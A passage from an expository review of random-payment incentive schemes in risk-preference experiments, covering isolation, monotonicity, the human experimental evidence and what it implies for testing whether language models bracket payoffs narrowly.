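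A narrow bracketer with these preferences also refuses both, so the answers reveal nothing about the bracket. The same is true of anyone who maximises expected utility. The expected utility of the compound lottery is

(1/n) × (expected utility of this answer) + (1 − 1/n) × (expected utility of the rest),

and the second term doesn't depend on this answer. The subject does best by picking the option with the higher expected utility in every question, just as if there were no others.

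In the price list, the chooser with u(x) = √x valued the 20-token gamble at 5 tokens when it faced the gamble alone. When all eleven rows counted and it bracketed broadly, it chose the gamble over sure amounts up to 9 tokens. If only one randomly drawn row counts, its certainty equivalent returns to 5, even if it considers all eleven rows together. So if a prompt announces that one randomly drawn answer will be paid, and the model believes this, a presentation effect can't be caused by payoffs adding up across answers.

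Random payment also weakens the incentive to answer carefully. On an eleven-row list, an answer that would lower the subject's payment by one token if it were drawn lowers it by an eleventh of a token on average. The truthful answer is still best in theory, but the gain may be too small to justify the effort of working it out.

### When the draw changes the preferred answer

The argument above relies on expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. Some other theories, including rank-dependent utility and the later version of prospect theory, replace probabilities with decision weights. For example, a chooser might give certainty its full weight, w(1) = 1, but underweight some lower probabilities, with w(0.8) = 0.60, w(0.5) = 0.42 and w(0.4) = 0.36. For simplicity, this example assumes that value is linear in money.

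This chooser can take 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. There is also a second question that pays 0 whatever the answer, and a coin toss decides which question counts. The toss halves every chance of winning:

| Option | Question asked alone | One of two questions paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000 | 1 × 3,000 = 3,000 | 0.42 × 3,000 = 1,260 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.60 × 4,000 = 2,400 | 0.36 × 4,000 = 1,440 |

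The order reverses because of how the weight changes with the chance of winning. Going from a 100% chance to an 80% chance reduces the weight by 40%, which is too much for a prize only a third larger to make up for. Going from 50% to 40% reduces the weight by only a seventh, and the larger prize more than makes up for that. This is called the common ratio effect because both chances of winning shrink by the same factor.

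Paying for one randomly drawn answer distorts a measured certainty equivalent more than the reversal suggests. When this is the only question, the chooser values the gamble at 2,400, well below its expected value of 3,200. If the experimenter keeps the second question and the coin toss but varies the sure amount, the chooser prefers the gamble until the sure amount reaches about 3,430, because 0.42 × 3,430 is about 1,440. A clearly risk-averse chooser would therefore appear slightly risk seeking, even though its preferences never changed.

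In an example from Cox and colleagues, the distortion affects two identical questions. The choice is again between $30 and a coin toss for $100, but the chooser now also weights the chance p of getting at least a given amount as p^0.9, so 50% counts as about 54%. If asked once, it still prefers the sure $30, by 5.48 to 5.36. If it is asked twice and one randomly drawn answer counts, its best plan is to take the $30 once and the toss once, which is worth 5.53. An experimenter would probably attribute the different answers to carelessness. An expected-utility maximiser never gains from mixing answers, because the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

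In both examples the chooser multiplies the chances of the draw by the chances of the gamble, so a 50% chance of playing a gamble that wins 80% of the time becomes a 40% chance of winning. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries. A chooser with the same decision weights could instead work in stages, first valuing the gamble at 2,400 and then applying the weight of 0.42 for the coin toss, which gives 1,008. The sure amount comes to 1,260, so this chooser would take the 3,000, as it does when the question is asked alone. Decision weights therefore distort the answers only if the chooser also reduces compound lotteries or lets the draw affect the comparison in some other way.

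### Conditions for truthful answers

A payment rule is incentive compatible if subjects do best by reporting their true preferences. Random payment is incentive compatible if subjects satisfy the independence axiom, which Zhang relaxes to allow for narrow bracketing. Under this axiom, a subject who prefers A to B also prefers (1/n)A + (1 − 1/n)C to (1/n)B + (1 − 1/n)C, so she does best by reporting that she prefers A.

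A different condition, monotonicity, covers the chooser who worked in stages. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, explain it with a list of twenty rows. Each row sets an even chance of $10 or $5 against a chance of $15, which rises by one-twentieth per row, and a twenty-sided die picks the row that counts. Suppose a subject prefers the first option up to row 13 and the chance of $15 from row 14 onwards, but considers reporting a switch at row 16 instead. Her true and false answers give her the same option on eighteen of the twenty rolls. On a 14 or a 15, the false answers give her the option she likes less, so they never leave her better off than the true ones.

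Monotonicity requires the subject to prefer one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good on every roll and something better on at least one. She may still think about the whole list, as long as she never picks a set of answers that is worse in this sense. The argument also holds if some rows are more likely to be drawn than others, provided that each row has some chance of being drawn.

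Brown and Healy report a theorem by Azrieli, Chambers and Healy that random payment is essentially the only incentive-compatible mechanism when monotonicity is the only link we may assume between a subject's preferences and her answers. The exceptions are experiments with a single question, where the experimenter can just pay for the answer, and certain sets of questions. Strictly, a condition slightly weaker than monotonicity is enough.

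The two coin-toss bets suggest why few other ways of paying work. Monotonicity compares sets of answers by what the subject gets on each roll, and it applies when she gets one of the options she has ranked. If the experimenter pays for both bets, she gets their sum, and her ranking of the separate bets doesn't determine how she ranks the sums. The loss-averse chooser refuses either bet alone but accepts the pair, and this doesn't violate monotonicity.

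Economists also call monotonicity compound independence, which is easily confused with the independence axiom. Brown and Healy, following the economist Uzi Segal, show how the two are related. Suppose a subject prefers A to B. By monotonicity, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. If she reduces compound lotteries, she treats each coin toss as a single gamble with the chances multiplied out. She then prefers the single gamble that mixes A with C to the one that mixes B with C, as the independence axiom requires. Monotonicity and reduction together therefore imply independence, so someone who reduces but violates independence must also violate monotonicity. The chooser in the decision-weight example violates monotonicity in this way, since it prefers the sure 3,000 to the gamble but prefers a coin toss for the gamble to a coin toss for the 3,000.

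Isolation is a stronger condition than monotonicity because it excludes any influence from the other questions, and every payment rule gives truthful answers when it holds. The table covers monotonicity and the conditions that Cox and colleagues list. "Yes" means the rule gives truthful answers for every chooser who meets the condition.

| Condition | Only one question asked | One random answer paid | All answers paid |
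|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence with reduction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No |
| None of these | Yes | No | No |

The entries for paying all answers have exceptions. Risk-neutral choosers answer truthfully under that rule, and so do choosers with constant absolute risk aversion if the gambles are independent.

Cox and colleagues also propose a form of pay-all that would get truthful answers from the chooser with decision weights and linear value. The experimenter assigns the better outcomes of every gamble to the same lottery tickets, then draws one ticket to settle all the gambles. With a hundred tickets, for example, every 80% gamble might win on tickets 1 to 80. Because the gambles win and lose together, none can hedge another. For this chooser, the value of the total is then the sum of the separate values, so it would take the sure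 3,000 however many other questions there were. The rule fails for a chooser with curved utility. If the utility and the decision weights are both nonlinear and the chooser reduces compound lotteries, Cox and colleagues know of no rule that guarantees truthful answers to several questions.

### Holt's criticism and the reply

The economist Charles Holt raised the problem in a 1986 paper on preference reversal, a pattern in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. This appears to show that their preferences are inconsistent, but Holt pointed out that a subject may see the experiment as one large lottery over all the questions. In that case, her answers are only sure to be truthful if she satisfies the independence axiom.

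Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, extended the criticism by showing that transitive preferences can produce preference reversals if they violate independence. The decision-weight example works similarly. That chooser takes a sure 3,000 over the gamble when this is the only question, but seems to value the gamble at about 3,430 when one of two questions is drawn for payment.

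Karni and Safra also proved that the design used in many of these experiments elicits certainty equivalents if and only if the subject's preferences fit expected utility. This result matters more for measurement than the explanation of preference reversal does, because experimenters often used the design to study people they suspected of violating expected utility. Cox and colleagues find the same problem in later studies that estimate both curved utility and decision weights from randomly paid answers. If those studies are right about people's preferences, the theory no longer guarantees that their subjects answered truthfully.

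Defenders of random payment reply that it works if subjects isolate, because a subject who answers each question as if it were the only one reports her true preferences, whatever form they take. Wakker makes this reply and cites a 1991 experiment by Starmer and Sugden as evidence that people do isolate. Reduction also seems unlikely, since a subject with twenty rows would have to multiply out the chances in all of them and compare the resulting lotteries. Kahneman and Tversky included isolation in the original version of prospect theory, so under that theory it isn't an extra assumption.

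The reply creates a problem for testing other theories. Cox and colleagues point out that if randomly paid answers contradict rank-dependent utility, for example, either the theory or the isolation assumption may be wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the experiment. Isolation can also fail without full reduction. One question may influence the answer to another even if the respondent doesn't multiply any probabilities, for instance by making an option look good in comparison.

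Wakker describes random payment as the only known real-incentive system for individual choice that avoids income effects. Asking each subject a single question also avoids them, but one row of a price list isn't enough to find a subject's certainty equivalent, so the practical case for random payment is stronger than the theoretical one.

Copland (2022), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomic Theory*, proposes an alternative called the random stopping procedure. After each answer, a random draw decides whether the experimenter pays for that answer and ends the experiment, or discards it and asks the next question. Discarded answers can no longer affect the payment. One drawback is that many subjects never reach the later questions. If each of eleven questions has the same overall chance of being the last, subjects answer six on average.

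The procedure removes past questions from the compound lottery but leaves future ones in. In the decision-weight example, suppose the choice between 3,000 and the gamble comes first, with an even chance of stopping there, and the chooser knows that the next question pays nothing. The chooser faces the same 50% and 40% chances as before and prefers the gamble. If the choice comes second, the earlier question no longer counts and the chooser takes the sure 3,000. Copland has to assume that beliefs about future questions don't affect present choices, which is easier to accept when subjects don't know what is coming.

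### Narrow thinking as an error and as a help

In Rabin and Weizsäcker's version of the Tversky and Kahneman problem, taking the sure gain and the risky loss cost people 10p in every outcome under the pay-all rule. If the experimenter pays for only one of the two choices, that comparison no longer holds:

| Answers | Possible payoffs with one choice paid |
|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +£2.40 (50%), £0 (12.5%), −£10 (37.5%) |
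| Risky gain and sure loss | +£10 (12.5%), £0 (37.5%), −£7.50 (50%) |

The second pair of answers has a higher best outcome and a higher worst outcome, but the first has a much higher chance of some gain. Neither pair dominates the other, so someone who looks at the whole lottery could reasonably prefer either. The problem used to identify narrow bracketers under the pay-all rule therefore can't be used to identify them under random payment.

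When subjects violate expected utility, the experimenter needs them to think narrowly. The chooser with decision weights reports its preference for the sure 3,000 if it ignores the draw, but misreports it if it works out the whole lottery. Narrow thinking therefore makes random payment reliable here, although it counts as an error when all payoffs add up.

Whether isolation is also good for this chooser depends on whether it is judged before or after the draw. Before the draw, the chooser values the whole lottery at 1,440 with the gamble and 1,260 with the sure amount, so isolation lowers that value by 180. Once the coin has picked the question, the chooser simply prefers 3,000 to the gamble. Some experimenters have let subjects revise their answers at this point. Cox and colleagues object that a subject who regards her original plan as binding may stick to it, and that subjects who expect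 a chance to revise have no reason to take their first answers seriously.

Complete isolation would also make random payment unnecessary, because a subject who always ignores the other questions gives the same answers when the experimenter pays for every answer. Random payment improves the measurement for subjects who think broadly, but in theory it does so reliably only if they satisfy monotonicity. For subjects who multiply out the chances, this means satisfying the independence axiom.

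## Experiments on whether people treat randomly paid questions separately

Paying for one randomly drawn question gives truthful answers if people isolate, meaning they treat each question as if it were the only one. Whether they do can't be settled by theory, so experimenters usually test it with two groups. One group answers a single question and receives whatever they choose. The other group answers the same question along with several others, and the experimenter draws one at random for payment. If people isolate, about the same share of each group should choose the gamble on the question they have in common.

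### What the two-group test can show

A difference too large to be due to chance is evidence against isolation, but it can arise in two ways. People may evaluate all their answers as one compound lottery and find that a different answer is now best, in which case random payment has distorted their answers. Or the other questions may have changed what people want, for instance by making a prize look small, in which case their answers under random payment may correctly reflect the new preference.

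Brown and Healy separate these explanations with a third group, which answers every question but knows in advance which one will determine their payment. This group differs from the random-payment group only in the payment rule, and from the single-question group only in having seen and answered the other questions. The comparison assumes that the payment rule doesn't change people's preferences, and Brown and Healy know of no independent way to check this.

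Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. People who maximise expected utility give the same answers whether or not they isolate, so their answers don't show which they do. The two effects may also cancel out, or some people may shift towards the gamble while others shift away from it. Many of the groups were small, too. With 40 people in each group and about half of them gambling, a gap must reach 22 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment would miss a true gap of that size about half the time.

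### Early support for isolation

Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Does the Random-Lottery Incentive System Elicit True Preferences?*, gave four groups of 40 subjects a booklet of 22 choices, with the last two on the same page. Two groups knew that only the final choice would count, while in the other two a die roll decided which of the last two counted. The order of these two choices varied between groups, so the experiment could test the effect of the payment rule on both. Brown and Healy calculated that the payment rule made a significant difference to one choice (p = 0.043) but not to the other (p = 0.356). When Starmer and Sugden pooled the two groups that rolled a die, the p-values were 0.051 and 0.14.

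This experiment is far from decisive, though researchers often cite it in support of isolation. With groups of 40, a p-value of 0.043 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points, unless nearly everyone chose the same option. If random payment did shift answers that much, it would matter for measurement.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) provide clearer support in *On the Validity of the Random Lottery Incentive System*. They ran three experiments designed to detect whether one question affects the answer to another, and found no differences that sampling variation couldn't explain. In the third, subjects made twenty choices on separate screens in random order. One group knew they would be paid only for one particular choice, a second group knew they would be paid only for a different one, and a third had an equal chance of being paid for each of the twenty. Comparing the first two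 groups with the third gave p-values of 0.685 and 0.120.

### A second question chosen to interfere

A person's answer to one question can change when an experimenter adds another question chosen to influence it. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice Problems, the Isolation Hypothesis and Random Incentive Mechanisms*, ran two experiments with 581 subjects at the University of Kiel. In the first, everyone chose between a sure €4 and a coin toss for €10 or nothing. Some subjects made only this choice. Others made a second choice, either between a sure €3 and a toss for €12 or between a sure €5 and a toss for €8. For these subjects, a separate coin toss decided which of the two choices was paid.

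The researchers expected the €12 toss to make the €10 toss look worse, and the sure €3 to make the sure €4 look better. They expected the other added choice to have the opposite effect. The second experiment was the same except that every sure amount was €1 higher. The table gives the share of subjects who chose the toss for €10. Where there are two figures, the first is for subjects who saw the added choice first.

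| Added choice | Toss against a sure €4 | Toss against a sure €5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 31% |
| Smaller sure amount or a toss for €12 | 52%, 59% | 29%, 34% |
| Larger sure amount or a toss for €8 | 81%, 79% | 53%, 43% |

In the first experiment, adding the better toss cut the share of subjects who gambled by 24 to 31 percentage points. Adding the worse toss made no difference, perhaps because 83% gambled anyway. In the second experiment, only the worse toss had an effect.

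Cox and colleagues report that four of the eight comparisons with the single-question groups contradict isolation, though one is significant only at the 10% level. An ordinary two-sided test on the published shares gives a p-value of about 0.18 for that one, so three of eight is a safer count. The effect in the second experiment doesn't depend on that comparison. With the two orders pooled, 48% of subjects who also saw the worse toss gambled, compared with 31% of those who made a single choice (p ≈ 0.03).

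Cox and colleagues argue that random payment requires isolation to hold in general, not just half the time. This is a good argument against simply assuming isolation. But because they designed the second choice to interfere, we can't infer from their results how often isolation fails in an ordinary set of questions.

Brown and Healy add that we can't tell whether random payment distorted these answers or the added choice changed what people wanted. The extra portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's tests also shifted language models' preferences, although no payment was involved.

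Price lists might cause similar interference. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt point out in an earlier version of the paper, *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice Problems and Random Incentive Mechanisms*, that the options in one row of a list can dominate those in another. On the token list for language models, a sure 9 is better than the sure 8 in the row before and worse than the sure 10 in the row after.

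Harrison and Swarthout (2014), in *Experimental payment protocols and the Bipolar Behaviorist*, also found evidence against random payment when they compared people who made one choice with people who made many. Their "bipolar behaviorist" is a researcher who believes that people violate the independence axiom when they compare two gambles, but relies on that axiom when paying for one of many answers. Assuming isolation would remove the contradiction. Their comparison doesn't include a group that saw every question and knew which one would count, so it also doesn't show how the other questions changed the answers.

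### Price lists and sure amounts

Putting a question in a price list may change how people answer it. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) tested this with 571 Mechanical Turk workers in *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists*. One question offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Of the 81 workers who answered it outside a list, 23% chose the gamble. Other workers answered it as row 11 of a 26-row list, in which the chance of winning $4 fell from 100% to 50% in steps of two percentage points. In that group, 45% chose the gamble.

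The researchers also halved the probabilities, so that workers chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. In this version, 30% chose the riskier option when the question was outside the list and 38% when it was on the list, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

Freeman and colleagues attribute this pattern to a special liking for certainty, like that of the chooser in the last section who took a sure 3,000 when asked one question but gambled when a coin decided which of two questions counted. Someone who chose a 90% chance of $4 in an earlier row may get nothing if the experimenter draws that row. The sure $3 in row 11 therefore can't make her payment certain, so it loses its special appeal. When both options are risky, neither offers certainty, so random payment doesn't have this effect.

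The argument is consistent, but the evidence for it is weak. If people have a special liking for certainty, the workers who answered outside the list should have gambled clearly less often when one option was certain. They gambled 23% of the time when one option was certain and 30% when neither was, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.38). It is also uncertain whether the list had a bigger effect when there was a sure option. The effect was 22 points with a sure option and 8 points without one, and the 14-point difference has a standard error of about 8 if we treat the two comparisons as independent.

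The list itself may also have raised risk-taking, apart from any effect of random payment. *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) describes a later experiment by Freeman and Mayraz in which people took more risk on a list even when they knew in advance which row would count.

One possible reason is that people tend to switch near the middle of a list. This list has 26 rows and starts with an obviously good gamble, a 100% chance of $4. Row 11, an 80% chance of $4, comes just before the middle, so someone who switches to the sure $3 around the middle still gambles on row 11, whatever she thinks of that gamble. A tendency to repeat earlier answers would have the same effect.

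### One list or twenty screens

Brown and Healy tested the payment rule and the display in the same setting. They used the twenty-row list from the last section and focused on row 14, which offers a choice between an even chance of $10 or $5 and a 70% chance of $15. The second option has a higher expected value ($10.50 versus $7.50), but it can pay nothing.

The first experiment randomly assigned 181 students to three groups. One group saw all twenty rows in a list and knew that a die would pick the row that counted. The second saw the same list but knew that only row 14 would count. The third saw only row 14. The software made the first two groups work down the list in order, but they could switch between the options as often as they liked.

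Brown and Healy recruited another 124 students for a second experiment. They repeated the first two conditions, but showed each row on its own screen, in a different random order for each student. The instructions referred to "screens" instead of "rows" to avoid suggesting a list.

| What subjects saw | What counted | Subjects | Chose the riskier option in row 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows in one list | One row at random | 60 | 51.7% |
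| All rows in one list | Row 14 | 60 | 70.0% |
| Twenty shuffled screens | One row at random | 61 | 59.0% |
| Twenty shuffled screens | Row 14 | 63 | 55.6% |
| Row 14 only | Row 14 | 61 | 55.7% |

On the list, random payment lowered the share choosing the riskier option by 18 percentage points compared with paying for row 14 (p = 0.041). On separate screens, the share was 3 points higher with random payment, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.697). Brown and Healy conclude that random payment records people's preferences when the questions are separate but not when they form a list.

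The standard two-group test would not have detected this. It compares students who saw only row 14, 55.7% of whom chose the riskier option, with students who saw the whole list under random payment, 51.7% of whom did. The list seems to have made students more willing to take the riskier option, as the 70.0% suggests, while random payment made them less willing, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Brown and Healy regard this as a coincidence that might not recur with other gambles, and the evidence that the list itself raised risk-taking is only marginal.

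They suspect that a list encourages people to treat all the rows as one large decision and to multiply each row's chance of being drawn by the chances within it, while people who see the rows on separate screens may never combine them. Violations of expected utility would then distort the answers only on the list. They present this as a conjecture because the experiment didn't directly measure whether people combined the rows or multiplied the chances.

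The result is important for anyone who uses price lists, but it is less secure than the two p-values suggest. A significant difference on the list and an insignificant one on the screens don't establish that the display mattered. That requires comparing the two differences, and the published shares give a p-value of about 0.08 for that comparison. Brown and Healy also ran the two experiments months apart, so they didn't assign students to the displays at random. And the second experiment both separated the rows and shuffled them, so we can't tell which change helped.

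### More contradictions on separate screens

Students chose less consistently when the rows were separated. On this list the chance of $15 rises from row to row, so a consistent person who has switched to the option offering that chance should never switch back. Under random payment, 33% of the students who saw separate screens switched back at least once, compared with 5% of those who saw the list.

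Nearly all the students who switched back on separate screens did so only once. Most contradictory answers fell within about four rows, as we would expect if people are unsure when the two options are close in value. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the switching, because students switched back slightly more often on earlier screens.

Brown and Healy disagree with some researchers' decision to reject shuffled lists because the answers are less consistent. They think that if only the separate screens record preferences correctly, then people's preferences are themselves inconsistent, and showing the questions together in a list hides this. A person who can see her earlier answers can make the next one agree with them even if she is unsure of it.

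But some of the contradictions must be mistakes. Row 20 offers a choice between a certain $15 and an even chance of $10 or $5, so nobody who wants more money would prefer the gamble. Under random payment, four of the 61 students who saw separate screens chose it and none of those who saw the list did, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Separate screens may therefore record genuine uncertainty better but also produce more careless answers.

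Under random payment, the list and the screens produced similar shares of people choosing the riskier option in each of the twenty rows, with no significant difference between the displays (p = 0.996). The group's typical switching point, a measure of average risk attitudes, was therefore about the same with either display, but how consistent people appeared differed greatly.

### The closest counterpart to one prompt or many

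Brown and Healy kept the questions, stakes and payment rules the same and changed how the questions were displayed, so their experiment is the closest to comparing one prompt with many for a language model. Showing the questions in a list corresponds to putting them all in one prompt, and showing them on separate screens corresponds roughly to giving each its own prompt.

The second match is looser because people remember earlier questions. A student on the twelfth screen has already seen eleven other rows, and the instructions have told her how the experimenters will choose the one that counts. A model that receives each row in a fresh request is given neither the other rows nor this rule. The separate screens are therefore more like a running conversation with the rows in random order. The students who saw only row 14 are closer to a model under separate presentation.

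Among people, the presentation effect on row 14 is small whichever comparison group we use. Under random payment, 51.7% chose the riskier option on the list, compared with 59.0% on separate screens and 55.7% of those who saw only that row. Neither gap is statistically significant. The early GPT models, by contrast, moved towards risk neutrality when they saw the rows together. The human experiment also shows that two opposing effects can leave an average unchanged, so a model with a presentation effect of zero could still be influenced by the other rows.

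### People who combine and people who don't

If some people treat each question separately and others evaluate all their answers together, random payment distorts only part of the sample. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, looked for such a mixture in a test of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known chances over unknown ones. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip. A second bag held two chips whose colours the subjects didn't know. Correctly guessing the colour of a chip drawn from the known bag paid €10, and from the unknown bag €10.20. Someone who gives up the extra 20 cents on either colour to bet on the known bag is strictly averse to ambiguity.

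In the control group, 84 subjects each picked a colour and then a bag, and half chose the known bag. In two other groups of 87, subjects chose a bag for a bet on red and another for a bet on blue, and one bet was picked at random to count. Only 25% and 29% chose the known bag both times. The share was about the same in two further groups, who made six choices instead of two.

Random payment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a subject chooses the unknown bag for both bets. Whatever the color of the chip drawn, she wins only if the bet on that color counts, so her chance is exactly one half, and the prize is €10.20 instead of €10. An ambiguity-averse subject who considers both bets together should therefore choose the unknown bag twice, while one who considers each bet separately should choose the known bag twice. Since the share of subjects who appeared ambiguity-averse fell by nearly half,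 Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the averse subjects combined their choices.

Careless answers may explain some of the fall, because subjects in the two-bet groups had to choose the known bag twice to count as averse, while those in the control group had to choose it only once. But averse subjects would have had to make mistakes in more than a quarter of their choices for this to halve the share. Purely random answers would also give 50% in the control group and 25% in the others, but the four possible pairs of answers would then be equally common. Instead, about two-fifths of the subjects chose the unknown bag twice, and at most a tenth chose it for red only.

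The researchers also tried drawing the bet that would count before subjects chose, and keeping the result in a sealed envelope. Someone who thinks in stages should then consider each bet separately, because the draw has already settled which one counts. Drawing first made no significant difference, so the subjects who combined their choices apparently didn't think in stages.

A follow-up with 215 subjects found a smaller effect. Aversion was 11 points lower under random payment (p = 0.093), which suggests that about a quarter of the averse subjects combined their choices. The pandemic forced the researchers to stop before reaching the planned 80 subjects per group.

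These fractions are inferred from differences between groups. Nobody classified individual subjects, and the results would look much the same if every averse subject combined the bets about half the time. The two bets also offset each other exactly, which is easier to notice than the effect of twenty rows with different odds. The results therefore don't show that half of all people combine their answers on an ordinary price list.

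### Paying for every answer instead of one

We can also test whether people treat questions separately by changing only the payment rule. Drichoutis and colleagues gave 610 online subjects five choices between a safer and a riskier option. They paid some subjects for one choice picked at random. They paid others the total from all five choices, divided by five to keep the stakes comparable, and settled the gambles with either a single draw for all of them or a separate draw for each. Other groups made the same choices hypothetically.

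Two of the five choices had no certain option and offered only a small chance of winning anything, for example a 25% chance of $1.50 or a 20% chance of $2.50. In these choices, people chose the safer option 23.5% of the time under random payment. When every choice counted, the share rose to 36% with a single draw and 33% with separate draws, although only the first increase was significant at the 5% level. In the two choices where the safer option was certain, the share was 60% under random payment and 54–55% when every choice counted, though these differences could be due to chance. The hypothetical groups showed no comparable rise in caution when every choice was supposed to count.

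The researchers call the change a portfolio effect, but people became more cautious, whereas the broad bracketer in the theoretical examples took more risk. Drichoutis and colleagues suggest that paying for every choice makes the payments feel more certain, and that people then choose more safely. The stakes were low, with an average bonus of $1.88. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the payment rule affects answers, but little evidence that people worked out the distribution of the total.

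### Why the experiments disagree

How the questions were displayed explains part of the disagreement. Brown and Healy collected nine comparisons, including their own, in which both groups saw all the questions and only the payment rule differed. Random payment made a significant difference in two of the three comparisons that showed the questions in a list, and in none of the six that showed them separately. Three of those six come from an experiment by Cox and colleagues, in which subjects received five choices on slips of paper and could have laid them side by side like a list.

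But separating the questions doesn't prevent all influence between them. In Kiel, each choice was on its own sheet of paper, and the added choice still changed people's answers, perhaps because the instructions had shown them all the options first. Separate screens seem to keep the payment rule from distorting answers, but people can still compare a prize with one they saw earlier.

The presence of a sure option is a less convincing explanation. Brown and Healy found a distortion in a row where neither option was certain, and Drichoutis and colleagues found their effect only where no option was certain, although they compared payment rules rather than displays. However, a sure option was present when the list clearly affected the online workers, and Freeman and colleagues give a reason why it should matter.

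The subjects also differed between experiments. Freeman et al. and Drichoutis et al. recruited online, while Brown and Healy recruited from a pool made up mostly of students who had taken an economics course. None of these researchers gave the same task to both kinds of subject, so we can't separate the effect of the subjects from the effect of the design.

Differences within each sample may matter more, because combining the questions changes a person's answer only if they also violate expected utility in the right way. Of the 42 online workers who answered both of Freeman and colleagues' questions outside a list, eight showed the special preference for certainty. If a fifth of a sample has such preferences and half of those people combine the questions, random payment changes the share of the sample choosing an option by 10 percentage points. An experiment would need nearly 400 people in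 each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, and most groups in these experiments had between 40 and 90.

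## Testing whether models combine payoffs

The experiments on people could detect narrow bracketing because they used gambles whose payoffs added up. In the main model experiments described so far, Mikaelson and colleagues, Ge and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster instead scored single choices, in which a model could receive the payoff of only one option.

Mikaelson and colleagues added a line about tallying tokens across rounds to one version of their prompt, which is the closest these studies come to summing payoffs. Their results table combines this line with the other added sentences, so we can't isolate its effect. Even if we could, the effect would be hard to interpret, because the line presents the tokens as real as well as cumulative.

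Ge and colleagues contrast their own prompts, in which the model only reads a list of past payoffs, with a study by Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) in which language models choose repeatedly. That study was designed to compare described odds with experienced ones. A model that has just seen a gamble pay badly may avoid it because it has learned something about the odds, which is different from adding up gambles whose odds it already knows.

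### Narrow framing in models from 2022 to 2024

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) set out to measure narrow framing, another name for narrow bracketing. The twelve models they tested date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are now dated. They asked each model sixteen questions from psychology and economics, repeating each question 100 times. They classed each reply as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither.

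The table shows two of the questions for the four largest models. The second, which involves a bonus, comes from a different part of the study, on attitudes to gains and losses.

| Model | Narrow framing: rational | Narrow framing: human-like | Bonus and gamble: rational | Bonus and gamble: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
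| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The narrow-framing question is a modified version of a problem by Tversky and Kahneman about travelling to save money on a purchase. People are more willing to make the trip when the item is cheap, even if the trip and the saving are the same. This is narrow in a sense, because they compare the saving with one price instead of everything they spend. Bini and colleagues list their version under risk preferences, but the original problem contains no gamble. The 81% and the two scores of 100% therefore don't show whether a model would add up two lotteries.

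Another difficulty is that when a question had several scenarios, Bini and colleagues presented them jointly, in one call, but told the model to treat each as completely separate. A model that follows this instruction will bracket narrowly across scenarios because the experimenters asked it to.

The question with the bonus is closer to what we need because the model has to combine two payoffs within a single scenario. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. With the bonus included, both scenarios offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and the risky loss every time. This suggests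 that they did not add the bonus to the outcomes. However, the two options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral model could also answer this way if it broke ties differently for gains and losses.

Llama 3 70B took the sure amount both times, which Bini and colleagues class as rational. These choices aren't good evidence that Llama combined the payoffs, since a narrow bracketer who dislikes risk in both scenarios would make them too. In the printed prompt, the sure amount is option B in both scenarios, so a model that always answers B would also score 100%. All of these models may also have been trained on the question, because it comes from Kahneman and Tversky's famous 1979 paper on prospect theory.

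Bini and colleagues also tried telling the models to consider totals. One prompt asked the model to act as a rational investor and follow a four-step procedure that began with listing every possible level of wealth, including what it already owned. Averaged over the twelve models, this did not reduce the biases on three questions about prospect theory, including the one with the bonus. A single sentence asking the model to think as a rational investor did slightly better, raising the share of rational answers across all the preference questions by about four percentage points. So models may still fail to combine payoffs even when the prompt explains how.

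### Why the best-known test fails

The pair of choices with £2.40 and £7.50, used to test people, can't show whether a risk-neutral model combines payoffs. Such a model gambles for the £10 gain, so it avoids the dominated pair even if it considers each choice separately.

A tie-breaking habit could make a model look as if it brackets broadly. With gains, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to take the sure amount whenever the expected values are equal. If it does the same with losses, it will take the risky gain and the sure loss, which is the combination that beats the dominated pair. An experimenter would see fifty good answers out of fifty and might wrongly conclude that the model had combined the payoffs.

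Losses also complicate the test for another reason, which is that the effect of loss wording can depend on the story around the choice. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices among three options with equal expected values, worded as either gains or losses. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% of the time in the gain version. In a story about changing careers, the loss version instead made them more cautious, and they chose the safe option 87% of the time, compared with 42% in the gain version. When Payne replaced the stories with bare mathematical descriptions for two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the pattern predicted by prospect theory disappeared.

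Some of this effect comes from the situation described rather than the framing. In the loss version of the championship story, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives a coach a reason to gamble however the choice is worded. Still, a model may not seek risk over losses when the gambles are given as bare numbers, and when they are given as stories, its risk seeking may vary with the story. Gambles over gains are therefore a safer choice for a test, provided that the model is clearly risk averse about them.

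### Gambles that current models turn down

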